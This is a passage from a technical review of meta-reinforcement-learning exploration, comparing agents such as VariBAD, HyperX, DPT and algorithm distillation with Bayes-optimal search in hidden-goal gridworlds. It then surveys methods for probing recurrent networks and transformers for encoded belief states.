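An agent can test any arm of a bandit in one pull, but in a gridworld it may have to walk several steps to test a single candidate goal cell, and each move changes its distance to the others. When the goal is hidden, the belief is uniform over the candidate cells not yet entered, so the Bayes-optimal policy is an efficient search path. On some standard grids, a counting argument is enough to find this path.

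### A corridor with four possible goals

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be at −2, −1, 1 or 2. The agent moves one position per step and recognises the goal only on reaching it. Let *T*(*s*, *C*) be the lowest expected number of steps to the goal from position *s* when *C* is the set of remaining candidates. Then

$$T(s,C)=1+\min_{s'}\frac{|C\setminus\{s'\}|}{|C|}\,T(s',C\setminus\{s'\}),\qquad T(s,\varnothing)=0,$$

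where *s′* is a neighbouring position and the fraction is the probability that the goal is not there. This is the Bellman equation again, with steps to minimise instead of reward to maximise.

The best policy sweeps one side and then the other. If it starts on the right, it checks positions 1, 2, −1 and −2 after 1, 2, 5 and 6 steps, an average of 3.5. An agent that turned back after position 1 and swept the left side before checking position 2 would reach positions 1, −1, −2 and 2 after 1, 3, 4 and 8 steps, an average of 4.

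Posterior sampling draws a target from the belief, walks there, and draws another only on arrival. Half the time, the first target is an end of the corridor, and the agent then sweeps correctly, taking 3.5 steps on average. Otherwise, the first target is 1 or −1, and the agent may turn back too early. From position 1, the next target is equally likely to be 2, −1 or −2, and the search takes an average of 3.5, 4.5 or 4 steps respectively. These average to 4, so the overall average is 3.75 steps.

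An agent that drew a new target at every step would do worse, because it could turn back before reaching one. The original decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) does worse still, because it learns nothing from an episode until it ends. At position 1, the ideal model stays put with probability 1/4 in case the goal is there, even if it has just found that position empty.

| Policy | Average steps to the goal |
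|---|---|
| Sweep one side, then the other | 3.50 |
| Posterior sampling, new target on arrival | 3.75 |
| Posterior sampling, new target at every step | 4.79 |
| Ideal original DPT, in one long first episode | 11.33 |

### An exact reference for Dark Room

Dark Room is a grid in which the agent observes only its own coordinates and receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the version that Lee and colleagues used for DPT, the grid has 10 × 10 cells, the agent starts in a corner, and each episode lasts 100 steps. Backward induction over every set of unvisited cells would involve about 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Fortunately, it is unnecessary. After *t* steps, no agent can have seen more than *t* + 1 cells, and a path that runs back and forth along the rows reaches this limit at every step. If the goal is equally likely to be in any cell, this path finds it after an average of

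$$\frac{0+1+\dots+99}{100}=49.5\text{ steps}.$$

The same path gives the highest possible return. An agent that reaches the goal at step *t* and stays there collects 101 − *t*, so the expected return in the first episode is about 51.5. In later episodes the agent walks straight to the goal, which is 9 steps away on average, and collects about 92, the same average return as an agent that knew the goal from the beginning. No policy can do better in any episode, so the sweep is Bayes-optimal however many episodes follow.

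An ideal DPT model has an expected return of only 1 in its first episode. Its actions do not depend on the current episode's rewards, so its position is independent of the goal's, and it has a 1% chance of being at the goal at each of the 100 steps. A random walk has the same expected return, as does the modified DPT in the posterior-sampling theorem, which draws one possible goal, walks there and stays until the episode ends, even if the goal is not there. The gap of about 50 in the first episode is therefore due to the objective, and better training cannot remove it.

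### How resets change the search

Resetting to the starting cell can save the agent steps. If episodes in the corridor lasted two steps, the agent could check 1 and 2, return to 0 without using any steps, and then check −1 and −2. The average number of steps to find the goal would fall from 3.5 to 2.5.

Resets can also make one path better than another that would otherwise be just as good. Consider a 3 × 3 grid with eight candidate cells:

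| | | |
|---|---|---|
| F | G | H |
| C | D | E |
| Start | A | B |

The agent could begin with A, B, E, H or with A, D, C, F. Both routes check four new cells in four steps. If there are no resets, the agent can continue either route through the remaining cells without revisiting any, and the search takes 4.5 steps on average.

If the agent returns to the start every four steps, the first route still allows an average of 4.5 steps, because the agent can check C, F, G and D in the second episode. After the second route, the agent has already searched both cells next to the start, so it can't check a new cell on the first step of the next episode. The best continuation visits A, B, E and H and leaves G for a third episode, which raises the average to 5.25 steps. An agent must therefore plan its first episode around the cells it will leave for the second.

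### VariBAD on the 5 × 5 board

Zintgraf and colleagues compared RL² and their own method, VariBAD, with a hard-coded Bayes-optimal policy on their 5 × 5 board. Both methods train on return, but VariBAD also gives its policy an explicit approximation of the belief. The reward is 1 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The agents trained on trials of four 15-step episodes, with the goal anywhere except in the area around the start.

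If that area consists of the starting cell and the three cells that touch it, there are 21 candidates. The first step always leads to an excluded cell, so the agent can check at most 14 candidates in the first episode. The best search checks 14 and leaves seven that all lie on one shortest route to the opposite corner. If the agent hasn't found the goal by then, it follows this route in the second episode and reaches the goal as quickly as if it had known the location. This explains why the Bayes-optimal policy in the paper matches the known-goal policy from the second episode onwards, while posterior sampling needs six episodes.

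Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD and RL² both came close to the Bayes-optimal return. But inspecting the individual runs showed that VariBAD had learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution in four of the 20 and RL² in none. In the other runs, the agents made the same mistake as in the 3 × 3 example by leaving cells for the second episode that were not all on one shortest path from the start.

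This mistake barely changes the return curves. A detour on a grid adds at least two steps. If it delays the discovery of one of the 21 possible goals by two steps, the expected return falls by 2 × 1.1/21, or about 0.10, compared with a Bayes-optimal return of about 37 over four episodes. The agents also had only a weak incentive during training to avoid the mistake, because with a discount factor of 0.95 a reward at the start of the second episode counted less than half as much as one at the start of the first.

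The researchers then ran the agents for two more episodes than in training. VariBAD maintained its performance, but RL²'s return fell after the fourth episode, which they attribute to instability in its memory. A Bayes-optimal agent would not lose a goal it had already found, so being close to optimal over the training horizon did not guarantee good behaviour beyond it.

### When training never finds the better search

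The 5 × 5 board is small enough for an untrained agent to reach the goal by chance and learn from the reward. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks where this is much harder. Its method, HyperX, adds two bonuses to VariBAD during training. One rewards unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, and the other rewards visits to states where the belief model predicts poorly. Both bonuses shrink over training, so that the agent eventually optimises return alone.

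The gridworld used to test HyperX has three rooms and three hidden goals, which give rewards of 1, 10 and 100 per step. The second goal becomes available only after the agent has reached the first, and the third only after the second. The agent has 50 steps. VariBAD learned to find the first goal and stay there. With a bonus for unfamiliar positions, it reached the second. Only HyperX learned to continue to the third, which is back in the room where the agent started. A bonus for positions alone gives the agent little reason to return to that room, but its belief has changed by then, and HyperX gives a bonus for new combinations of position and belief.

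The results cover three training runs and don't include a Bayes-optimal return. There is still a large gap between VariBAD and the optimum, because an agent that stays at the first goal earns at most 50, while a single step at the third goal earns 100. These figures don't establish how close HyperX came to the best route.

In another task, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle, and the agent can walk around the circle to search for it or take a penalty to climb a mountain and see it from the top. Climbing has the higher expected return. HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs, whereas VariBAD and RL² always searched the circle. In the bandit experiment of Wang and colleagues, a network trained on reward learned to give up immediate reward to pull an informative arm, but getting the information took only one action.

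Such failures can also occur when an agent's beliefs are accurate. In a third task, a simulated running robot has to find out whether forward or backward is the rewarded direction, and it receives no reward until it is more than five units from the start. As in the corridor sweep, the best strategy is to run far enough one way to find out, then turn back if necessary. One agent received the exact belief, which has only three possible values here, but still had an average return of −3.0. With the bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and belief, the return rose to 824. The first agent therefore failed because training had not found a good way to use accurate information.

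### Dark Room results for AD and DPT

The best-known gridworld results for imitation-trained transformers include no Bayes-optimal reference. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation (AD) on a 9 × 9 Dark Room with 20-step episodes that start in the centre. They used RL², trained for a billion steps, as an approximate upper bound, and AD matched its final return.

The grid's 80 cells around the centre divide into four blocks of 4 × 5 cells, each with a corner cell next to the centre. The agent can sweep one block per episode without revisiting a cell, so it finds the goal within four episodes and after 40 steps on average, which is the lowest average possible. AD was evaluated over 1,000 episodes. Its final return shows that it eventually finds the goal and goes back to it, but is little evidence of how efficiently it searched.

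In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested DPT on the 10 × 10 version, using 80 cells as training goals and the other 20 for evaluation. In one test, DPT received a fixed dataset from a random policy and then acted for an episode. The dataset's average return was 1.1, close to the expected value of 1, while DPT's was 61.5.

This large improvement does not measure exploration. Lee and colleagues observed that DPT walked directly to the goal whenever the dataset contained it. Direct walks earn about 92 on average, so DPT could score 61.5 by walking directly to the goal in two thirds of the tests and earning nothing in the rest. A proper reference would be the return of a Bayesian agent that received the same datasets and, whenever a dataset did not reveal the goal, searched the cells that the dataset had not ruled out.

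In the online test, the agents started without data. Over 40 episodes, DPT solved the tasks faster than AD on average. Its final return was also higher than the return RL² reached after four episodes, the number RL² had trained for. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm starting from scratch made no significant progress.

These results do not show that DPT has the better objective. An ideal RL² agent sweeps the grid in its first episode and collects a reward of about 92 in each later episode, the highest average possible when every cell is equally likely to be the goal. The RL² agent in this experiment fell short of that but did about as well on training goals as on new ones, so the new goals were not the main reason. The shortfall may be due to incomplete training or to the limited capacity of its network, which had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

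DPT's labels also make its early search uneven. In training, the optimal action moves the agent vertically to the goal's row, then horizontally. If all 100 cells are equally likely, an ideal model with an empty dataset moves vertically 90% of the time and horizontally 9%, and otherwise stays put. It usually moves towards the side with more rows, which keeps it near the middle. In more than 80% of first episodes, it would never enter the row farthest from the start, although that row contains 10% of the possible goals.

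In another variant, Lee and colleagues fixed the goal in a corner but shuffled the effects of the actions. After 100 random interactions, DPT inferred the effects correctly in all 20 held-out cases and achieved a return of 83, which is optimal even for an agent that knows the task. The comparison therefore needs no Bayes-optimal calculation.

### Other references in recent work

More recent gridworld experiments also compare agents with baselines that are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. The planning agent of de Vries and colleagues concentrated its visits on the goal by the fifth and sixth episodes, and it did better with a larger planning budget. Their comparison agent, a version of RL², did not learn, so we can't tell from this comparison how close the planner came to the best search.

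Rentschler and Roberts reported that their language-model agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random play and a policy that always wins in Frozen Lake. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because an agent that does not know the map cannot always avoid the holes on its first attempts. Still, their agent clearly could have done better, since its worst failures involved repeatedly walking into walls.

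*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) tests an in-context agent on 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids and on Frozen Lake. It scales returns so that random play scores 0 and the optimal average return scores 1. If this optimum assumes knowledge of the task, even the Bayes-optimal policy will score below 1 at first. In the 10 × 10 Dark Room, for example, it would score about 0.55 in its first episode.

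| Agent | Environment | Strongest reference |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | 5 × 5 hidden goal | Bayes-optimal policy |
| HyperX | Three rooms, three goals | Other trained agents |
| AD | 9 × 9 and 17 × 17 Dark Room | RL² after long training |
| DPT, online | 10 × 10 Dark Room | Other trained agents |
| Agent of de Vries and colleagues | Gridworld with uncertain rewards | RL², which did not learn |
| Agent of Rentschler and Roberts | Frozen Lake | A policy that always wins |

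Kuo and colleagues take a more informative approach by choosing tasks with tractable Bayes-optimal solutions. For one of these tasks, they derive the optimal policy by value iteration over beliefs. Standard hidden-goal grids would also qualify, since a short program or a counting argument gives the missing Bayes-optimal reference.

### Goals held out of training

Researchers often reserve some goals for testing, to check that an agent has learned to search rather than memorised a list of locations. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses the same split of 80 training goals and 20 test goals in a 10 × 10 Dark Room. Reserving goals is a sensible test of generalisation, but it complicates the comparison with a Bayes-optimal policy.

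If the training program draws only 80 goals, the literal task prior gives the other 20 cells a probability of zero. A Bayes-optimal agent for that prior enters those cells only on its way to others. If it checks all 80 training goals without finding the reward, the posterior is undefined, because every possible task has been ruled out. The same happens if it finds a reward in a held-out cell, because that cell's prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

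Success on held-out goals therefore departs from exact Bayesian behaviour for the literal training set. It suggests that the network learned something closer to a rule that the goal can be anywhere. This is better for most purposes, but it makes the search for training goals slower. Searching only those 80 cells could take about 40 steps on average if their layout allowed an uninterrupted path, compared with about 50 for sweeping the whole grid.

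The theoretical guarantee for DPT does not cover held-out goals either. Lee and colleagues' regret bound includes a factor at least as large as the ratio of any task's test probability to its training probability, which is infinite for a held-out goal. DPT still performed about as well on the 20 test goals as on the training goals, which is evidence that the network generalises, not that it performs the posterior sampling the theorem describes.

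Laskin and colleagues studied how many training tasks this takes, using a 9 × 9 grid where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The possible positions of the key and door give 6,561 tasks. AD models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve with experience on new tasks. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and the best models were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

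The problem is less severe for bandits with continuous payoff rates. A new bandit almost never has exactly the same rates as a training bandit, but many training bandits have similar rates, and the prior covers the whole range. VariBAD's 5 × 5 board avoids the problem because training and testing use the same set of possible goals.

A comparison with held-out goals should therefore use two reference policies, one for the 80 training goals and one for all 100 cells. An agent's search path before it finds the goal can show which policy it resembles. An agent that follows the literal prior enters held-out cells only on the way to other cells, while an agent that has learned the general rule searches them like any others.

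## Looking inside the network for the posterior

Two agents can act alike while storing different information. If a coin has come up heads twice in four tosses, one network might store only the counts of heads and tails, and another the whole sequence. Under a uniform prior, both would predict heads with probability 1/2. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that meta-training should produce a memory that tracks a sufficient statistic of the history. On small problems, researchers can check this by computing the exact belief after every history and comparing it with the network's internal state.

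### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts the belief from the network's state. To fit one, researchers run the network on many episodes and save its state *h_t* at every step, while an ordinary program computes the exact belief *b_t* from the same history. The simplest probe is a linear regression, which finds the matrix *W* and vector *c* that minimise the total squared error. Its score on new episodes is

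$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert Wh_t+c-b_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert b_t-\bar b\rVert^2},$$

where *b̄* is the average belief. A score of 1 means that the probe recovers the belief exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average every time.

The probe's score depends on how the researchers express the belief. For coin tosses with a uniform prior, the target could be the number of heads *s* or the posterior mean (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* tosses. Over 20 tosses, a probe given only the time step would score 0.38 on the number of heads, because that number tends to grow during an episode, but zero on the posterior mean.

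### Controls for a probe

A high score can come from the probe, the inputs or the choice of test data, rather than from a belief that the network computed. Several controls help to distinguish these cases.

A probe should be tested on histories that were not in its training data. Neighbouring steps of an episode have similar states and beliefs, so a random split of time steps puts near-copies of the test points into the training data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on a random fifth of the positions in each sequence and tested them on the rest. It then repeated the test with held-out blocks of consecutive positions and with held-out sequences, and found similar scores for most of its data sources. When bandit episodes are short, holding out whole episodes may not be enough. Five coin tosses have only 32 possible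 outcomes, so 500 training episodes will contain nearly all of them, and a flexible probe could memorise the answer for each.

Researchers should also fit the same probe to the raw history. This is a demanding control on a Bernoulli bandit, because a linear probe can recover the counts perfectly from the raw history. The number of successes on an arm is the sum, over all steps, of an input that equals 1 when the agent pulled that arm and won. A perfect score on the network's state might therefore only mean that the network kept its inputs. Limiting the probe to a linear function stops it from doing a complicated calculation of its own, but doesn't remove this problem.

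Balcells and colleagues also shuffled the beliefs so that each state was paired with the wrong one, and the scores fell close to zero. This rules out the possibility that the probe was just fitting noise, but a network that only copied its inputs would also pass this control.

A model that predicts the next symbol must represent the probabilities of the possible symbols, and these already contain some information about the belief. As a further control, Balcells and colleagues therefore checked whether the network's states contained more information about the belief than those probabilities did. The equivalent control for an agent is to predict the belief from its action probabilities alone.

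### Why an untrained network can pass

The most revealing control is a network of the same design with random weights. Suppose that a network's memory is a single number that starts at 0 and changes after each toss by the rule

$$h_t=\tfrac12\,(h_{t-1}+x_t),$$

where *x_t* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. No training has shaped this rule, yet every sequence of a given length leaves a different number. Heads, heads, tails, tails leaves 3/16, and tails, tails, heads, heads leaves 12/16. In binary, the digits after the point are the tosses themselves, with the latest first. A flexible probe can learn to count the ones and so recover the belief exactly, although the network has only kept a record.

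Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, measured how much of a probe's score could be achieved with an untrained network. Their recurrent networks took no actions and learned only to predict future reward, in a task taken from experiments on mice. An odour signals that a reward will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, and in one version the reward does not arrive on 10% of trials. The exact belief is a distribution over 25 hidden states, which track how long the network has been waiting and whether it is waiting for an odour or a reward.

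A linear probe explained 61% of the variation in the beliefs for networks trained on the version without omissions and 67% for networks trained on the version with omissions. Before training, when the weights were random, a linear probe explained 38% and 41%, or about three fifths of each final figure.

To guard these scores against very fine encodings, Hennig and colleagues added noise to each unit, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the standard deviation of the unit's activity. In the coin example, this much noise would blur all but the last five or six tosses.

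Echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and never trained, could predict reward nearly as well as trained networks when the weights were suitably scaled, and a linear probe could still read beliefs from them. But their states changed differently over time. After an odour with no reward, the exact belief returns to its resting value in about 15 steps, whereas the best random networks took about 200. The exact belief also takes longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. Every trained network with 50 units showed this difference, but the random networks on average did not.

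Hennig and colleagues also found that a network with only two units could predict reward accurately, even though a probe recovered much less of the 25-part belief from it, so good performance did not require the whole belief.

### What agents keep when they train on reward

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that do choose actions. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action, then measured the mutual information between the network's state and the exact belief:

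$$I(h;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

This is the number of bits of information that the state provides about the belief. It counts every kind of dependence, linear or not, so a network that stored its whole history would get the highest possible score.

One task was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 cells long. The first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. During training, return rose along with the network's information about the belief, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the maximum return. In a longer maze, a maze with random movements, and two versions of a mountain walk, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60.

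The total number of bits does not show which part of the belief the network holds. An agent that follows the best policy in the 50-cell maze visits 102 states equally often, so its state carries 6.67 bits of information. The agent's position accounts for 5.67 of these bits and the treasure's location for one. A network could therefore hold well over 5 bits and still lack the one it needs to choose which way to turn.

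Lambrechts and colleagues tested the role of relevance more directly by adding variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward. During training, the network's information about these variables fell while its information about the useful part of the belief rose. This change continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. A poor score on a probe for the full belief may therefore mean that the network has discarded irrelevant information.

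The information also rose on histories produced by other policies, including random play, though it was lower when the actions were noisier. Histories from other policies matter for bandits because an agent's own play may contain few pulls of the worse arm.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, replaced an agent's memory instead of probing it. They compared an ordinary RL² agent with one whose memory they erased after each episode. From the second episode on, they gave the second agent the task's identity as an input. They reasoned that if the two agents behaved alike, the RL² agent must carry a belief about the task in its memory.

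The two agents behaved alike. On a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, both averaged a total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls. In a corridor with two possible goals, both searched for the goal on the first attempt and walked straight to it on the second.

These tasks are too simple to show that the network represents a belief, because one informative result reveals which task the agent faces. On the bandit, an agent that repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss also averages 9.5. This strategy needs only the last action and reward, which RL² receives at every step, so RL² could reach this score without memory. The result supports the weaker conclusion that task identity is enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour.

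### State-machine simulation

A probe tests whether the belief can be computed from the network's state. Mikulik and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether the network's state can be computed from the belief, and checked that translated states still produce the same outputs. Their method adapts a definition from computer science, in which one machine simulates another if there is a map φ between their states such that matched states lead to matched states on every input and give the same outputs.

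Neural networks never match exactly, so the researchers measured the error of the best map they could learn:

1. Give both agents the same history. In the bandit tasks, the trained network played, and the program fed its pulls and rewards to the Bayes-optimal agent as well.
2. Record the states of both agents. The network's state had 64 numbers in prediction tasks and 512 in bandits. The researchers reduced it to two to four principal components, the directions along which it varied most, to match the size of the sufficient statistic. They then rescaled the components to equal variance.
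3. Train a small neural network φ on 500 episodes to turn one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the state dissimilarity, which is the average squared error of the map.
5. Put each mapped state into the receiving agent and compare its output with that of the original agent. The difference is the output dissimilarity.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in the other direction.

If *N* is the agent whose states the map reads and *M* is the one that receives them, the state dissimilarity is

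$$D_s(N\to M)=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\varphi(s^N_t)-s^M_t\rVert^2\big].$$

The output dissimilarity *D_o* is the behavioural measure described earlier: the Kullback–Leibler divergence for prediction tasks and the absolute difference in reward for bandits.

The coin example shows why both directions are necessary. If the one-number network has an output rule that counts the ones in its memory and predicts optimally, the map from network to belief is perfect, as are its outputs. But the map from belief to network fails because it receives only the counts, while the network's number also depends on the order of the tosses. After four tosses with two heads, that number may be 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 or 12 sixteenths, and the best the map can return is the average, 7.5 sixteenths. The nearest numbers that the network can produce are 7/16, which encodes three heads, and 8/16, which encodes one. With these,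 the network would predict heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3 instead of 1/2.

The network in this example never makes a bad prediction of its own, so an output error in the belief-to-network direction can only mean that the network draws distinctions that the belief does not.

### Mikulik and colleagues' structural results

Across their 14 prediction and bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks' states mapped onto the Bayes-optimal states with almost negligible state and output errors. When they mapped the Bayes-optimal states onto the networks' states, the state error was low in most tasks, but the output error was noticeable in some of them.

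They suspect that the networks keep information that a minimal statistic would leave out, such as the order of heads and tails, which cannot be recovered from the counts.

The procedure may also explain some of the error. When the researchers put a mapped state into the network, they filled in only the two to four main components and set all the others to their average. After training, those other components carried 3% to 12% of the variation. If the network's output depended on them, the translation would lose information even from a network with a perfectly minimal memory. A map to the full state would show how much of the error arises this way.

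Untrained networks also had low state errors on bandits, often no higher than those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network maps nearly every history to a different state, as in the coin example. The untrained networks did not resemble the Bayes-optimal agent once the comparison included outputs.

A conference reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper raised a related doubt about the structural result. The map φ has three hidden layers and might do much of the computation itself. The reviewer suggested applying the same analysis to an agent that sees only the last few observations. This agent should fail the network-to-belief test, because even a powerful map cannot recover tosses that its input does not contain. A low error would reveal a fault in the method.

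Another reviewer asked how the results depend on which player generates the shared histories. Histories generated by the trained network cover the situations it normally encounters, but may leave out some that a slightly different policy would reach.

### Adding a prediction objective

Kuo and colleagues applied the method to a wider range of tasks and asked whether a different training objective gives states closer to the belief. They compared RL² with a version with separate predictive modules. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a narrow bottleneck layer, which is the policy's only input.

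In RL², reward trains the whole network. In the predictive version, reward trains only the policy, while the recurrent layer and bottleneck learn to predict the next observation *o* and reward *r*. The bottleneck outputs a distribution *q_t* over a hidden variable *m*, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q_t}\big[\log p(o_{t+1}\mid m,a_t)+\log p(r_{t+1}\mid m,a_t)\big]-0.01\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

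The last term penalises changes from one step to the next, so *q_t* should move only as far as the new evidence justifies. Two histories that lead to the same belief also imply the same predictions about the future. The penalty encourages the network to merge their representations, and training on reward has no comparable effect.

The experiments covered six classes of task:

- a two-armed Bernoulli bandit with 40 pulls
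- a dynamic bandit with 300 pulls, in which each arm switches at random between two payoff rates
- the Tiger task, in which one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100, and the agent can pay 1 to listen for a clue that is right 70% or 80% of the time
- a dynamic Tiger task, in which the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step
- an oracle bandit with eleven arms and six pulls
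- a cart that moves along a track towards one of two hidden goals and receives noisy rewards

Kuo and colleagues took the shared histories from the Bayes-optimal agent's play. Both kinds of network came close to the optimal return on most tasks, but only the predictive version did so on the oracle bandit and on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy.

The table gives average state dissimilarities for the bottleneck, in hundredths, on tasks that cover all six classes.

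| Task | RL², network to belief | Predictive, network to belief | RL², belief to network | Predictive, belief to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, unequal payoff rates | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
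| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

On the dynamic bandits and all the Tiger tasks in the table, the map from network to belief was at least as accurate for RL² as for the predictive version, so a researcher who used only a probe would have concluded that RL² represented the belief at least as well. The predictive version did better on these tasks only in the map from belief to network, which suggests that its bottleneck holds less information beyond the belief.

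The size of that advantage is harder to judge. Errors in the belief-to-network direction are in units of the network's activations, so doubling every activation would quadruple the squared error. The rescaling that Mikulik and colleagues used removes this effect. Dividing each error by the variance of the target states would also make different networks comparable.

RL² had a bottleneck of the same size, so the narrow bottleneck alone did not produce the improvement. The belief-to-network errors stayed high for both versions in the recurrent layer before the bottleneck.

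#### The oracle bandit

The oracle bandit has the same range of payouts as Wang and colleagues' task with an informative arm. A payout of 0.3 from the informative arm, the oracle, means arm 3 is the winner. Wang and colleagues' agent, which solved the task, received this information through a separate input for each arm, whereas the agent here receives only the payout.

RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently act on the result, which is the simpler step. In the predictive version, the network must forecast the payouts of later pulls. This provides a direct training signal for decoding the number the informative arm reveals, even before the policy has learned to use it.

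RL² had a network-to-belief error of 0.51 hundredths in its recurrent layer and 6.45 hundredths in its bottleneck. This difference does not show that the recurrent layer decoded the oracle's answer and the bottleneck lost it, because the shared histories came from the optimal agent, which pulls the winning arm on every pull after the first. From the second pull on, the network can identify the winner from the latest action, which it receives as an input. Only the state immediately after the oracle's payout tests whether the network can decode the number, so researchers should score that step separately.

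#### Changed tasks and ablations

Kuo and colleagues then took networks trained on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and tested them on the same task with 80% accuracy, without further training. The predictive version had an average return of −15.94, close to the optimum, and RL² had −25.56.

They interpret this as a better representation leading to better generalisation. But RL² had already fallen short of the optimum on the 70% task, so it may have started the new task with a worse policy. It would be fairer to train both versions on the 80% task, where both came close to the optimum, and test them on the 70% task.

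In another test, the networks trained first on oracle bandits whose winning arm was always among arms 1 to 5, then on ones whose winning arm was among arms 6 to 10. The predictive version learned the new arms faster.

Removing the penalty on changes in *q_t* raised the output error of the belief-to-network map by 0.56 on the oracle bandit. The same map's state errors fell slightly on the dynamic bandit with identical arms, and from 0.132 to 0.032 on the cart task. The network can therefore form a belief-like state without the penalty in some tasks, but the oracle bandit results depended on it.

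In a separate ablation, Kuo and colleagues trained the predictive version's recurrent layer and bottleneck on reward as well as prediction. This helped slightly on the two-armed bandit but gave no consistent gain elsewhere. They conclude that prediction accounts for most of the improvement in the representation.

They also varied the width of the bottleneck from 1 to 32 on the oracle bandit. With a width of 1 or 2, both the return and the match with the belief were poor. At larger widths, the match stayed good even when the layer was much wider than necessary.

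These experiments show that a prediction objective changes the representation and, on hard tasks, the policy. They do not show that the policy improved because the states became more like beliefs. The prediction objective also gives the network a training signal at every step, which could help it learn even if its states remained redundant.

### Beliefs in transformers

Much recent work on transformers concerns models that predict sequences. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models text from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols while moving between hidden states. After the language models had read thousands of symbols, linear probes recovered the belief, which is the distribution over the current hidden state, with peak scores between 0.83 and 0.99.

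The language models did not use all of this information in their predictions. In each of the four families of processes, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols. A separate readout trained on the models' internal layers usually predicted better than their final outputs did.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two simple automata that respond to each other. If the automata start independently, the exact belief splits into a separate belief about each. Linear probes recovered both beliefs with scores of at least 0.992, and the transformer kept them in separate parts of its internal state. Hiding one automaton's outputs made the two beliefs inseparable, and the trained transformers then needed more dimensions to represent them.

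The encoding does not have to be linear. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined the language model Llama 3.2 as it processed numbers drawn from a normal distribution whose mean jumped from 300 to 700. The model's internal states moved along curved surfaces as its estimate of the distribution changed. A straight line between two points on such a surface can pass through states that the model does not normally produce, like the average of 7.5 sixteenths in the coin example.

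For transformers trained to act, the clearest decoding result still comes from Wu and colleagues' tool-selection task, where agents with different strategies encoded the posterior almost equally well.

### Changing the encoded belief

A probe shows that information is present, and an intervention tests whether the network uses it. Researchers change only the part of the internal state that encodes the belief and check whether the output changes as it should.

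Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one automaton in the transformer's state with the belief from a different sequence. They compared the transformer's next prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction for the edited belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the transformer's normal accuracy. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried.

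Balcells and colleagues made similar edits in language models. When they wrote the correct belief into the part of the state the probe had identified, predictions stayed about as accurate as in the unedited model. Predictions became much less accurate when they wrote in an unrelated belief. *The Shape of Beliefs* also reports interventions, which follow the curved surfaces instead of straight lines.

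All three studies edited predictive models, so they don't show whether an exploring agent's actions follow its encoded belief. The closest test on meta-trained agents is the belief-to-network half of state-machine simulation, which puts a state reconstructed from the belief into the network and reads the output. A low output error means the belief contains enough information to reproduce the network's behaviour. But the reconstructed state represents the same history as the original, so a successful reconstruction leaves the behaviour unchanged. The missing experiment would replace the encoded belief with a different one and compare the agent's next action with the Bayes-optimal action for the new belief.

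Different policies must respond differently to the edit. Changing a failure on an arm into a success would make almost any sensible agent more likely to pull that arm. A more informative edit changes the uncertainty about an arm without changing its mean.

In the earlier four-pull example, arm A gives a reward with a known probability of 0.6, and the belief about arm B is Beta(1, 1). Writing in one success and one failure for B changes this belief to Beta(2, 2). The mean is still 0.5, but B is now less likely to be much better than A. With four pulls left, the expected total reward under the new belief is 2.343 for starting with B and 2.400 for staying with A.

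| Policy | Next pull under Beta(1, 1) | Next pull under Beta(2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | B | A |
| Greedy | A | A |
| Posterior sampling | B with probability 0.40 | B with probability 0.35 |

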